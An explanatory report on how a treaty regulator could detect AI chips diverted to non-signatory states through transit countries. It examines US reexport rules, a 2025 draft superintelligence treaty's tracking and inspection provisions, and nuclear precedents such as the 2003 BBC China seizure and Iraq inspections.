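# Detecting AI chips that reach non-signatories of an export treaty through third countries

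## What a chip export treaty would have to detect

AI chips are processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. They usually reach the buyer inside a server, a rack-mounted computer that holds eight or more of them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have kept moving them there through third countries. Counting allegations alone, the research group Epoch AI puts the total at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

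An export treaty would make this kind of restriction a shared duty rather than one country's policy. Its signatories would agree to keep AI chips from reaching certain states outside the treaty, and would accept inspections to verify this. No such treaty is in force, although researchers published a draft of one in 2025. The treaty's regulator would face the same problem that US officials already face, which is that a chip can be lawfully exported to a lawful buyer in a permitted country and still end up in a prohibited one.

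*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It favours tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and they need not be large, since advances in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. In the low-technology version of chip tracking, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This works only if someone also prevents smuggling, because the counts would not reveal a chip that was smuggled before anyone declared it.

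### The nearest existing arrangements

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses and polices US exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. Its rules still apply after the goods leave the country. *What is a reexport?*, BIS's guide for companies abroad, lists the goods covered outside the US: goods of US origin, foreign goods in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value (25 per cent for most destinations), and some foreign goods derived from US technology, if they are going to specified destinations. A trader in Malaysia who ships a controlled server to another country may therefore need a US licence. Without one, the trader risks civil penalties and the loss of access to US exports.

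US agencies sum this up as "the law follows the goods", but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how little that guarantees in practice. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and an extradition. Tracing chips that already belong to a foreign company may be impractical without a formal agreement between the two governments, because it requires access to company records and possibly inspections on foreign soil.

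The closest multilateral system is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 participating states. They agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each state controls exports of those goods under its own laws and is solely responsible for deciding whether to allow a particular sale. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes the group's decisions as politically binding, which is weaker than a treaty obligation. Participants exchange information, and every six months they report on trade with destinations outside the group, covering arms transfers and certain dual-use sales and refusals. The Arrangement's published procedures include no inspections.

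Its membership also fits the chip trade badly. Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists, because the group decides by consensus. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates are not members. If a member sold listed servers to a company in Singapore, the sale might appear in a six-monthly report, but Singapore would have no duty to report where the servers went next.

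A newer initiative does include Singapore and the Emirates. On 15 November 2026, they and eight other governments, including the United States, Japan and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of a US-led effort on AI supply chains called Pax Silica. The declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). It provides for five working groups but, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), creates no legal obligations comparable to those of a treaty. A separate US project, a proposed pilot in Panama, comes closer to detection. It would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to identify suspicious freight (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*,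 2026). As of 17 November, the outlet had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract or started work.

### Forbidden destinations and transit countries

A state outside the treaty could be the destination that the signatories want to keep chips from, or a transit country that the chips only pass through. The two cases pose different problems for an inspector.

The treaty's designers could expect non-signatories not to cooperate and plan for that. If the treaty banned all exports of controlled chips to a non-signatory, any such chip that turned up there after the treaty took effect would be evidence of a violation. In a transit country, the same chip may be legal. The country may import thousands of chips for its own universities and cloud companies and send a small fraction onward. Neither the presence of chips there nor a rise in imports would prove a violation, so inspectors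 would have to find out what happened to particular chips after they arrived.

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Inspectors could question an exporter in a signatory state, read its accounts and see what it told customs. If the chips then went to a third country that had not signed, inspectors would have no right to open the crate, demand the importer's invoices or see the local customs declaration. The evidence would still exist in a warehouse log or a customs database, but that country's government would have no treaty obligation to release it and might refuse, for example to protect commercial secrets or its own trade with the destination. Inspectors might then know that chips had left a signatory and that similar chips were running in a state barred from receiving them, but be unable to link the two.

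Smugglers of US-controlled chips appear to deliberately exploit gaps between jurisdictions. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from trade and company records, finds that China has acquired restricted chips through gaps in coordination and enforcement. A source closer to the trade says in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* that goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies to hide their origin.

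Commercial pressure can replace some of the missing legal power. A treaty could require exporters to sell only to buyers who consent to inspection, in any country, and could cut off those who refuse. This would probably work on a cloud company that also wants next year's chips, but it would have much less effect on a front company that exists for a single deal.

### The records behind one server

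Nvidia designs the chips in an eight-chip server, a contract manufacturer makes them, and a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell assembles the machine. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the builder, and others buy through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They supply many smaller resellers around the world, and a reseller supplies the data centre. The table follows a server that takes this longest route.

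| Who handles the server | What record they hold | Where that record ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Sales records; a unique cryptographic identity inside each chip | At the server builder |
| Server builder | Serial numbers and invoices; the licence and export filing if it is the exporter | At the distributor |
| Carrier | Air waybill or bill of lading; tracking data | At the delivery address, with no proof of what the crate held |
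| Distributor | Purchase orders, invoices, any end-use statement | At the reseller |
| Reseller | Invoices, warehouse receiving reports | At the data centre, and often under another country's laws |
| Data centre | Intake records, inventory by serial number | At its own door |
| Later buyer | Whatever the two parties choose to write down | Often nowhere an inspector can look |

Each firm in the chain knows its own supplier and customer, but none needs to know the whole chain. A regulator who wants to trace all of it has to collect information from several companies in several countries.

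The regulator's own files do not show what a site holds today. A US exporter must enter the details of a shipment in a government system before the goods leave, and BIS and the customs service can both read them. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that those filings, like licence applications, record cumulative shipments rather than current holdings, and that the general US record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with a special pre-approval, known as Validated End User status, must keep such logs and report twice a year. For other sites, the last official record may be years older than a machine's latest move.

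Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's conduct only if they have "knowledge" that it means to divert the chips. They must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller is also liable, at least in principle. Documents can be false, however, and Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks alone to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

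A treaty could improve the part of the chain inside signatory states, for instance by requiring every data centre there to keep an inventory, but it could not impose the same duty on a reseller in a non-signatory.

### A shipment through two countries

In a hypothetical case, a server builder in country A, a signatory, sells 50 servers containing 400 chips to a data centre in country C. The export authorisation names that data centre, and the cargo flies via country B. Neither B nor C has joined the treaty, and the forbidden destination is country D.

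In B the servers are in transit, passing through on their way to C. A freight company unloads them, stores them for two days and puts them on a different airline with a new waybill. This is transshipment, the movement of goods through a transit country with a change of carrier or paperwork there, and it is an ordinary part of air freight. The servers are stored in a free trade zone, an area beside the airport where companies can hold goods and send them on with lighter customs formalities. Stanford's *Reexport* (2021) explains that US rules treat goods that a carrier unloads and reloads along the way as exports to the country they are going to. A's records therefore list C as the destination, and B may not appear in them at all.

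The regulations that BIS administers apply to everything in the United States, including goods in a US foreign trade zone and goods passing through the country. But B decides how closely to watch its own zone.

The servers reach C, and the buyer clears them through customs. A month later the buyer sells them to a trading company, which flies them to D. This is a re-export, meaning that goods are sent on from a country that had imported them. The US legal definition, in BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a little wider and covers any shipment of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. Companies legally re-export goods every day. This re-export is a violation because it is also a diversion, meaning that the goods went to a user and a country other than those in the authorisation.

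The same 400 chips could be diverted in other ways, each leaving different evidence. Suppose the freight company replaces the papers while the crates are in B's free trade zone, relabels the servers as "computer parts" and sends them straight to D. C never records an import, so A's records show an export with no matching arrival. Someone who compares A's and C's records, a technique known as mirror statistics, might notice. Or suppose the servers stay in C, and the buyer hands them over to a subsidiary of a company from D. They cross no further border, so the handover creates no customs record to compare.

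Smugglers can also combine methods. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides chip smuggling into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from the port, and transshipment, and identifies 11 tactics across these stages. Harithas argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, partly because they underestimate how effective several tactics can be together.

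### Detection and interception

A treaty regulator would have three sources of evidence. Customs records show that goods crossed a border and how they were described, if the records haven't been falsified. Intelligence from informants, intercepted messages or secret surveillance can reveal a plan or a buyer missing from the paperwork. A site inspection can establish whether the chips are at their declared location, but not where any missing chips have gone.

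Each is weak without the others. Counting the chips at a site is of little use unless the inspector has a record of which chips should be there. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, failed to detect a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq partly because it at first relied on inspecting known sites. The agency later began to weigh a broad range of information about each state.

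These sources also differ in how quickly they reveal a diversion, which affects whether the regulator can intercept the chips or only detect the diversion. Detection means finding out that a diversion happened, even long afterwards, while interception means stopping the goods on the way. An inspector who visits the data centre in C after six months and finds empty racks has detected a diversion, but the 400 chips are already in use in D. The regulator can still punish the seller, refuse the buyer's next order and revise its estimate of D's computing capacity, but it is unlikely to get the chips back.

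Interception requires more. The information must arrive while the shipment is still in transit, which may be only days for air freight, and must be specific enough to identify one consignment. An official must also have the legal power to hold the cargo. The treaty could provide such an official in A, but in B and C only the local authorities could act, under their own law and if they chose to.

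## What inspectors could demand under a 2025 draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) is the fullest draft of a treaty on AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, provide fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Their aim is much broader than export control. Signatories would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers knew how to develop it safely. They would also limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors could verify those limits only if they knew where the chips were, so much of the text concerns finding and tracking chips. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration,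 call its numbers best guesses, and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

China, the main target of current US controls, would be a founding member alongside the United States, and chips could move between the two under supervision. The treaty would forbid sending chips to any state that had not joined, including those used as transit countries.

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) keeps records, coordinates inspections and approves chip transfers, but any Council member can veto its decisions.

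### The size of cluster that signatories must declare

Article V requires each signatory to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Article II defines such a cluster as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on one task. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so adding a third in the same building creates a covered cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

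The 16-chip threshold follows from the treaty's limits on training. Article IV requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, and bans runs above 10^24. A run of C operations on n chips takes C / (n × s) seconds, where s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. The calculation behind the threshold assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed, which makes s about 10^15 for an H100. Sixteen H100s would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could train small models, but a run above 10^24 FLOP would take too long to be practical. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the threshold should exclude most household and personal use.

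The threshold also determines how small a diversion the regulator has to detect. If three servers can form an illegal cluster, the regulator has to notice the loss of three servers, or even of one that goes to a buyer who already has two. A higher threshold would allow for larger losses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in several treaty proposals. Miotti and colleagues would require licences above 10^17 operations per second, which is about 100 H100s, or roughly 13 servers. Aguirre would require them above 10^18, which is about 1,000 H100s, or roughly 130 servers.

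The table compares how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the 10^24 limit with how hard they would be to find. The registration dates are Scher and colleagues' targets for domestic authorities and inspectors. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of sites that nobody has tried to conceal.

| H100-equivalents | Servers of eight H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration | What is visible from outside |
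|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large site, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Water-cooling plant that is unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 125 | 12 days | Day 10 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 13 | 117 days | Day 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not assessed |

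The difference in visibility between 10,000 and 1,000 chips matters because satellites can observe a country without its permission. But Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. In it, software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, though a state that tried to conceal its chips might hide 10,000 or more.

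Scher and colleagues also expect small clusters to be a problem. Article V gives signatories 120 days to find and register all covered clusters, but their timetable allows two years for those with between 16 and 100 H100s. Any clusters that remain hidden weaken the rest of the system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on how chips are used depend on the share of relevant chips that inspectors monitor, but leaves open how large that share would be.

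### Tracking chips from the factory

Because small clusters are hard to find, the draft relies on keeping track of new chips from the start. Under Article VI, the CTB coordinates monitoring of each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until it is installed in a declared cluster. A factory where inspectors cannot monitor the chips must stop making them.

This is feasible because few companies can make AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. However, Taiwan's disputed status could prevent it from signing. The paper cites Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States, under which the agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation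 Treaty. A transit country that did not want to join the chip treaty could, in principle, accept inspections in a similar way.

Article V covers chips already in use. Each signatory gives the CTB a register of its covered clusters, including locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days. It must announce any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead. The CTB must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips count as working chips until the CTB certifies their destruction, so an owner cannot declare a batch scrap and then sell it. Avellar and Grunewald propose registers and location checks for the narrower purpose of enforcing US export controls, and suggest that this would test methods for a later international agreement.

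Article VI sets a presumption of approval for transfers between signatories and a presumption of denial for sales or transfers to non-signatories. Even ordinary processors made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process would need authorisation and tracking if bound for a non-signatory.

Scher and Thiergart described most of these tools a year earlier, but as separate measures. Under chain-of-custody tracking, firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. Under multilateral export controls, members share a list of controlled countries, and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. The rules could name either the forbidden destinations or the permitted ones. The 2025 draft combines custody records with export controls and permits exports only to signatories. It adds prior approval and the right to watch a transfer, which should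 make false paperwork riskier. Serial numbers remain a weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined adversary could defeat them, and recommend giving each chip a more secure identity, such as a private cryptographic key.

### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Under Article X, the CTB would rely on what signatories' intelligence agencies learn from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources, since it would have no intelligence service of its own. Signatories would promise not to obstruct each other's surveillance or hide chips from it. The article encourages but does not require them to look for dangerous AI activities in non-signatories. The paper proposing the treaty argues that a requirement is unnecessary because any government that understood the danger would want to watch for it anyway.

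Article X also provides for challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. A signatory with credible information about dangerous AI activities can ask the Executive Council for an inspection. If the Council agrees by consensus, the country where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which makes it harder to remove servers before the inspectors enter. Both the country under inspection and the one that requested it must approve the inspection team. Each country must accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

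Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could block any inspection, including one on its own territory. Article X partly compensates by having both countries run independent verification efforts with access to all of the CTB's information. Smaller signatories would have to persuade both powers to allow an inspection, or rely on Article XI, which lets any signatory demand an explanation from another. The recipient must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

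### What would happen if 500 servers disappeared

Suppose a company in one signatory sells 500 servers, containing 4,000 H100s, to a data centre in another. The cargo plane lands in a non-signatory, where a freight company unloads the servers for a connecting flight, but they never reach the buyer.

The exporting country must notify the CTB at least 14 days before a shipment departs. The exporting and receiving governments must coordinate with the CTB on the route, custody and receipt of the cargo. The CTB has its best chance to prevent the loss at this stage, when it can refuse to approve a stop in a non-signatory. The draft does not expressly forbid such stops. Article VI presumes that a "transfer" to a non-signatory will be denied, but Article II does not define "transfer", so it is unclear whether a few hours in a warehouse there would count.

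When the servers fail to arrive, the buyer's country should inform the CTB as part of coordinating their receipt, but the draft sets no deadline for this. If the buyer were complicit and nobody reported the loss, the missing serial numbers might go unnoticed until the next update of the register, up to 90 days later. In a working data centre, 4,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit in about three days.

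Inspectors could investigate thoroughly at both ends of the route. Article V gives them access to facilities, transport hubs and records in signatory countries, so they could establish whether the servers were on the plane and question the exporter and the buyer. If another signatory suspected that the buyer had staged the loss, it could request a challenge inspection, but it would have to know which site to name.

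Inspectors would have no authority inside the transit country, and the Executive Council could only ask its government for information. A warehouse worker there could contact the CTB confidentially, and signatories would offer the worker and their family asylum. But the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers would not bind the worker's own government.

Intelligence agencies might eventually trace the servers to a building in the transit country. At about 4 megawatts, the building would be too small for satellites to distinguish reliably, so the agencies would probably need an informant or an intercepted message. Even then, inspectors could enter only if the country's government consented.

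If a non-signatory refused to cooperate, signatories could turn to Article XII, which covers states both inside and outside the treaty. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the article allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be proportionate and based on credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence or is about to do so. The draft presumes that purpose when someone develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the training limits, but not when they merely possess stolen servers. Signatories agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a non-signatory that was hit would not have agreed to this.

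### If a member leaves

A signatory could also import chips legally and break the agreement afterwards. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to make shared export controls robust against this. Presumption of approval makes this worse, because a country planning to leave could first build up a large stock of chips or pass some on to a non-signatory.

Article XV of the 2025 draft requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, to remove its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Article VI is stricter on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because chips typically remain useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing them. The Council must approve each equipment sale by consensus, based partly on the risk that the buyer will withdraw. It may also cap worldwide chip production to prevent stockpiling.

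These rules depend on the departing country cooperating, either willingly or for fear of the consequences of refusing. The paper cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. It also mentions stronger safeguards that the draft does not include. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips could require a licence that several countries must regularly renew. Such a licence would also make diverted chips less useful, unless someone found a way around it.

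### Objections and the authors' replies

One objection is that the system is too intrusive. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective but invasive, and Article VII goes further by requiring continuous monitoring inside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips and the power to track researchers. They reply that narrow powers and multilateral control would limit abuse, and that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarianism because it could give between one and ten people control of superintelligence. This argument depends on their view of superintelligence, so it would not persuade a government that only wanted to keep chips from a rival.

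The authors also cite precedents for close supervision, including the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, cites such precedents too, but warns that they do not make the treaty easy. For sensitive sites such as military data centres, Article VII allows less physical access and more automated checks, although the authors admit that other members may find this unfair. Scher and Thiergart give another reason to track chips rather than search for data centres. More than 80 per cent of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large site would enter many that had no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

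Companies may also fear for their trade secrets. Article X requires the CTB to protect confidential information, and inspectors may tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency works under similar rules, with criminal penalties for staff who leak. They also suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of sales records instead of complete files. But Article X also obliges the CTB to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A cloud company in a third country would therefore be disclosing its locations and equipment to the home governments of its main competitors. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither power would trust the treaty without its own analysis, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks.

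Finally, some states may prefer to stay outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the combined influence of the United States and China to bring in nearly all other countries, with sanctions to persuade holdouts. The main reward for joining is access to chips, since only members may buy and operate them in large numbers. A country that wants its own data centres therefore has a good reason to join, but a weaker one if it can get chips through smugglers. A transit country may also have less reason to join, since it may want few AI chips for itself and profit from passing them on to others.

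The restrictions on ordinary processors could matter more to a country with a large electronics trade, and so could licensing rules that single out transit countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes another possible incentive: an international organisation that would certify whether states met common standards. The review compares this to the EU AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market.

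The draft leaves non-signatories one legal source of computing power, which is to rent chips in members' monitored data centres. This option reduces the pressure on them to join, but also their need for smuggled servers. According to the paper, members could withdraw it if necessary.

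## Intelligence reports and the 2003 seizure of the BBC China

In non-signatory countries, inspectors under the 2025 draft treaty would depend on what governments' intelligence agencies learned and chose to share. Such intelligence led to the interception of a nuclear shipment in October 2003. The United States and Britain had learned that the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, the last leg of their journey. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or, if they enrich it further, for bombs. With help from the ship's owner and the German and Italian governments, the United States and Britain diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts.

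The seller was a network centred on Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Libya bought some older machines in the 1990s, received two of a more advanced type in September 2000, and then ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. The order required about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence institute RUSI. Suppliers and shippers in 13 countries took part, including Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Singapore and Turkey.

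### Through Malaysia and Dubai

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described the route. The Singapore subsidiary of a German metal company sold 300 tonnes of aluminium to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory with about 30 staff near Kuala Lumpur. SCOPE machined the metal into parts and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The customer was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai. SCOPE's staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tahir had sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to the factory, and Tinner took back the drawings after each job and erased the copies on the factory's computers.

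SCOPE's paperwork named Aryash Trading Company in Dubai as the recipient of all four shipments. One packing list gave the address of another company, Gulf Technical Industries, but on Tinner's instructions the goods went to a third, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. Police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya. An auditor who checked only SCOPE's factory would have seen a completed sale to Dubai.

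Tahir then sent the containers on. The ship's manifest listed them as "used machine parts", according to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), which draws on interviews with nine former officials.

The parts themselves were hard to interpret. The police listed more than 25,000 pieces of nine types, including 2,208 casings, but no rotors, the spinning tubes that enrich the uranium. Specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute studied photographs and could not confirm that the pieces belonged to a centrifuge. The police concluded that SCOPE had not known what the parts were for and had broken no law. Malaysia was itself under suspicion and had an interest in that conclusion, but the specialists' difficulty is believable because pumps and flanges have many uses. Knowing who had ordered these parts and where they were going made them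 incriminating.

### How the reports became evidence

That knowledge came from sources inside the network, apparently including Tinner. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* describes Tinner as a source for the CIA, although Swiss prosecutors say the formal relationship began only in 2003. Before relying on such a source, an agency has to ask whether they could know what they report and what they stand to gain. The Institute notes that Tinner's family was making considerable money from the Libyan order at the time.

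Analysts then look for corroboration from independent sources. Two informants who heard the same rumour from one freight agent count as a single source. In this case, gathering the intelligence took years. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had only scattered clues about Khan in the 1990s. By April 2000 it had signs that enrichment equipment was going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By March 2002 it knew that Khan was working through associates in Dubai and had production in Malaysia. Later reports identified banks and shipping companies.

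The agencies could have acted sooner. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, argued that it was better to keep watching, because seizing the first suspicious shipment would have let the rest of the network regrow. While they watched, Libya kept receiving equipment. The cargo in Taranto was the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment, and parts had been reaching Libya in large quantities since December 2002. In Zawya (2004), David Albright, the Institute's president, called Libya's purchases "a major intelligence failure and a major failure of export controls". A US official replied that Washington had known about them. Both could be right, because the agencies knew about the trade for several years and did not stop it.

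To stop it, the agencies had to share what they knew with governments that could act. The operation against Khan had been so secret that, even in Washington, Tenet often briefed only the president. The agencies now gradually told more people.

| Date in 2003 | Who received information | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf | Khan had sold Pakistan's nuclear secrets; Tenet produced drawings as proof |
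| By 3 October | Germany, Italy and the ship's owner | The BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts |
| 7 October | Libya | The cargo was in Western hands |
| 10 November | Malaysia | Some of the seized boxes had SCOPE's logo on them |
| 20 December | IAEA | Libya had a secret nuclear programme |
| 31 December | The public | US officials described the interception to reporters |

Germany could approach the shipowner, and Italy could open the containers. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks with Libya, gives some of the credit to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led group of states that had agreed to help each other intercept weapons cargoes. Without a country willing to search the ship in its port, the same intelligence would have served only as a record of what Libya had received.

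Officials at Taranto removed five 40-foot containers, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that they missed another container of centrifuge parts. It reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it. Tahir also told Malaysian police that castings and a dynamo for Libya's centrifuge workshop got through on the same ship, and that electrical equipment followed via Dubai two weeks later.

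Once officials had the parts, they could confront people with them without revealing their informants. Malaysian police could use the logo on the boxes to identify a factory to investigate, regardless of who had provided the original tip. A British officer used the seizure to challenge Libya, which let in a team of US and British experts twelve days later and renounced its weapons programmes on 19 December. The seizure was not the only cause, since Libya had opened talks in March, but before the seizure Libya had refused to let anyone verify its claims. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that officials found a system there built to operate 1,000 centrifuges.

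US officials told the press only that they had acted on intelligence. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, praises the operation but withholds the methods used to locate the ship.

### What the nuclear inspectors had missed

Libya's declared reactor at Tajura had been under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, since the early 1980s. The agency did not know that Libya had irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the reactor between 1984 and 1990, or that it had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 1985, 2000 and 2001.

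Iraq had exposed the same weakness on a larger scale. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, where the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. In November 1990 the IAEA announced that it could account for all the nuclear material under safeguards in Iraq, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1990). That was probably true, but Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme that had about 20,000 staff and cost $10–15 billion, by the Washington Institute's estimate.

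After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The first team still found no proof of a secret programme, although it noticed that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had an enormous power supply. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. A second team followed them to a military camp, where guards refused entry for three days while the magnets disappeared. The next time, the inspectors arrived at a camp without warning. During the argument at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

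The inspectors used intelligence to decide where to look, and their legal powers let them go there and collect evidence they could show to others. The draft treaty's challenge inspections combine intelligence and legal powers in a similar way, but only inside signatory states.

The IAEA also changed its routine work. Between 1991 and 1993, its Board asked it to verify that states' declarations were both correct, listing only what was really there, and complete, leaving nothing out (IAEA 2013). Completeness is much harder to check. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state provides more information and opens more locations to inspectors. An article in the IAEA's bulletin argues that with these powers inspectors could have prevented most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha.

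The IAEA now judges a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, which it calls the State-level concept (IAEA 2014). VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021) traces disagreements over the approach that surfaced among member states in 2012. Russia in particular objected that the agency might rely on intelligence from governments with their own motives. The approach also does not make up for missing legal access. Libya accepted an Additional Protocol only after its programme had come to light, and a transit country could likewise stay outside a chip treaty.

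### Rules for sharing intelligence

The IAEA is cautious about using information that states provide about each other. According to its *Information collection and evaluation*, states provide this information voluntarily, and it makes up a very small part of what the agency uses. The agency first validates it, then compares it with declarations, inspection results and satellite images, and raises any inconsistencies with the state concerned. In early 2003, this kind of checking revealed that documents the United States had supplied about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fake.

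Governments usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. They may also remove details that could identify the source, as they did for the inspectors in Iraq. This protects informants but makes a report harder to evaluate, because the recipient may not know whether two reports come from the same person.

The draft chip treaty would conflict with that condition, because its technical body must pass everything on to the United States and China. If a third government had an informant in a smuggling ring that supplied a company with connections in Beijing or Washington, it might well keep the report to itself, or share it privately with one country that could stop the cargo. A better rule would let whoever supplies a report restrict who sees the details about its source, while still letting inspectors question the supplier about those details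 in confidence.

### The aluminium tubes

Accurate intelligence about a purchase can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. Its analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, partly because Iraq had specified a strong alloy and precise dimensions. Most US intelligence agencies accepted this conclusion in an official estimate in October 2002.

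Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were a poor shape for a centrifuge and their walls were too thick, but they closely matched those in the 81-millimetre artillery rockets that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau shared these doubts. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence linking the tubes to centrifuges, and searches after the US-led invasion supported the rocket explanation.

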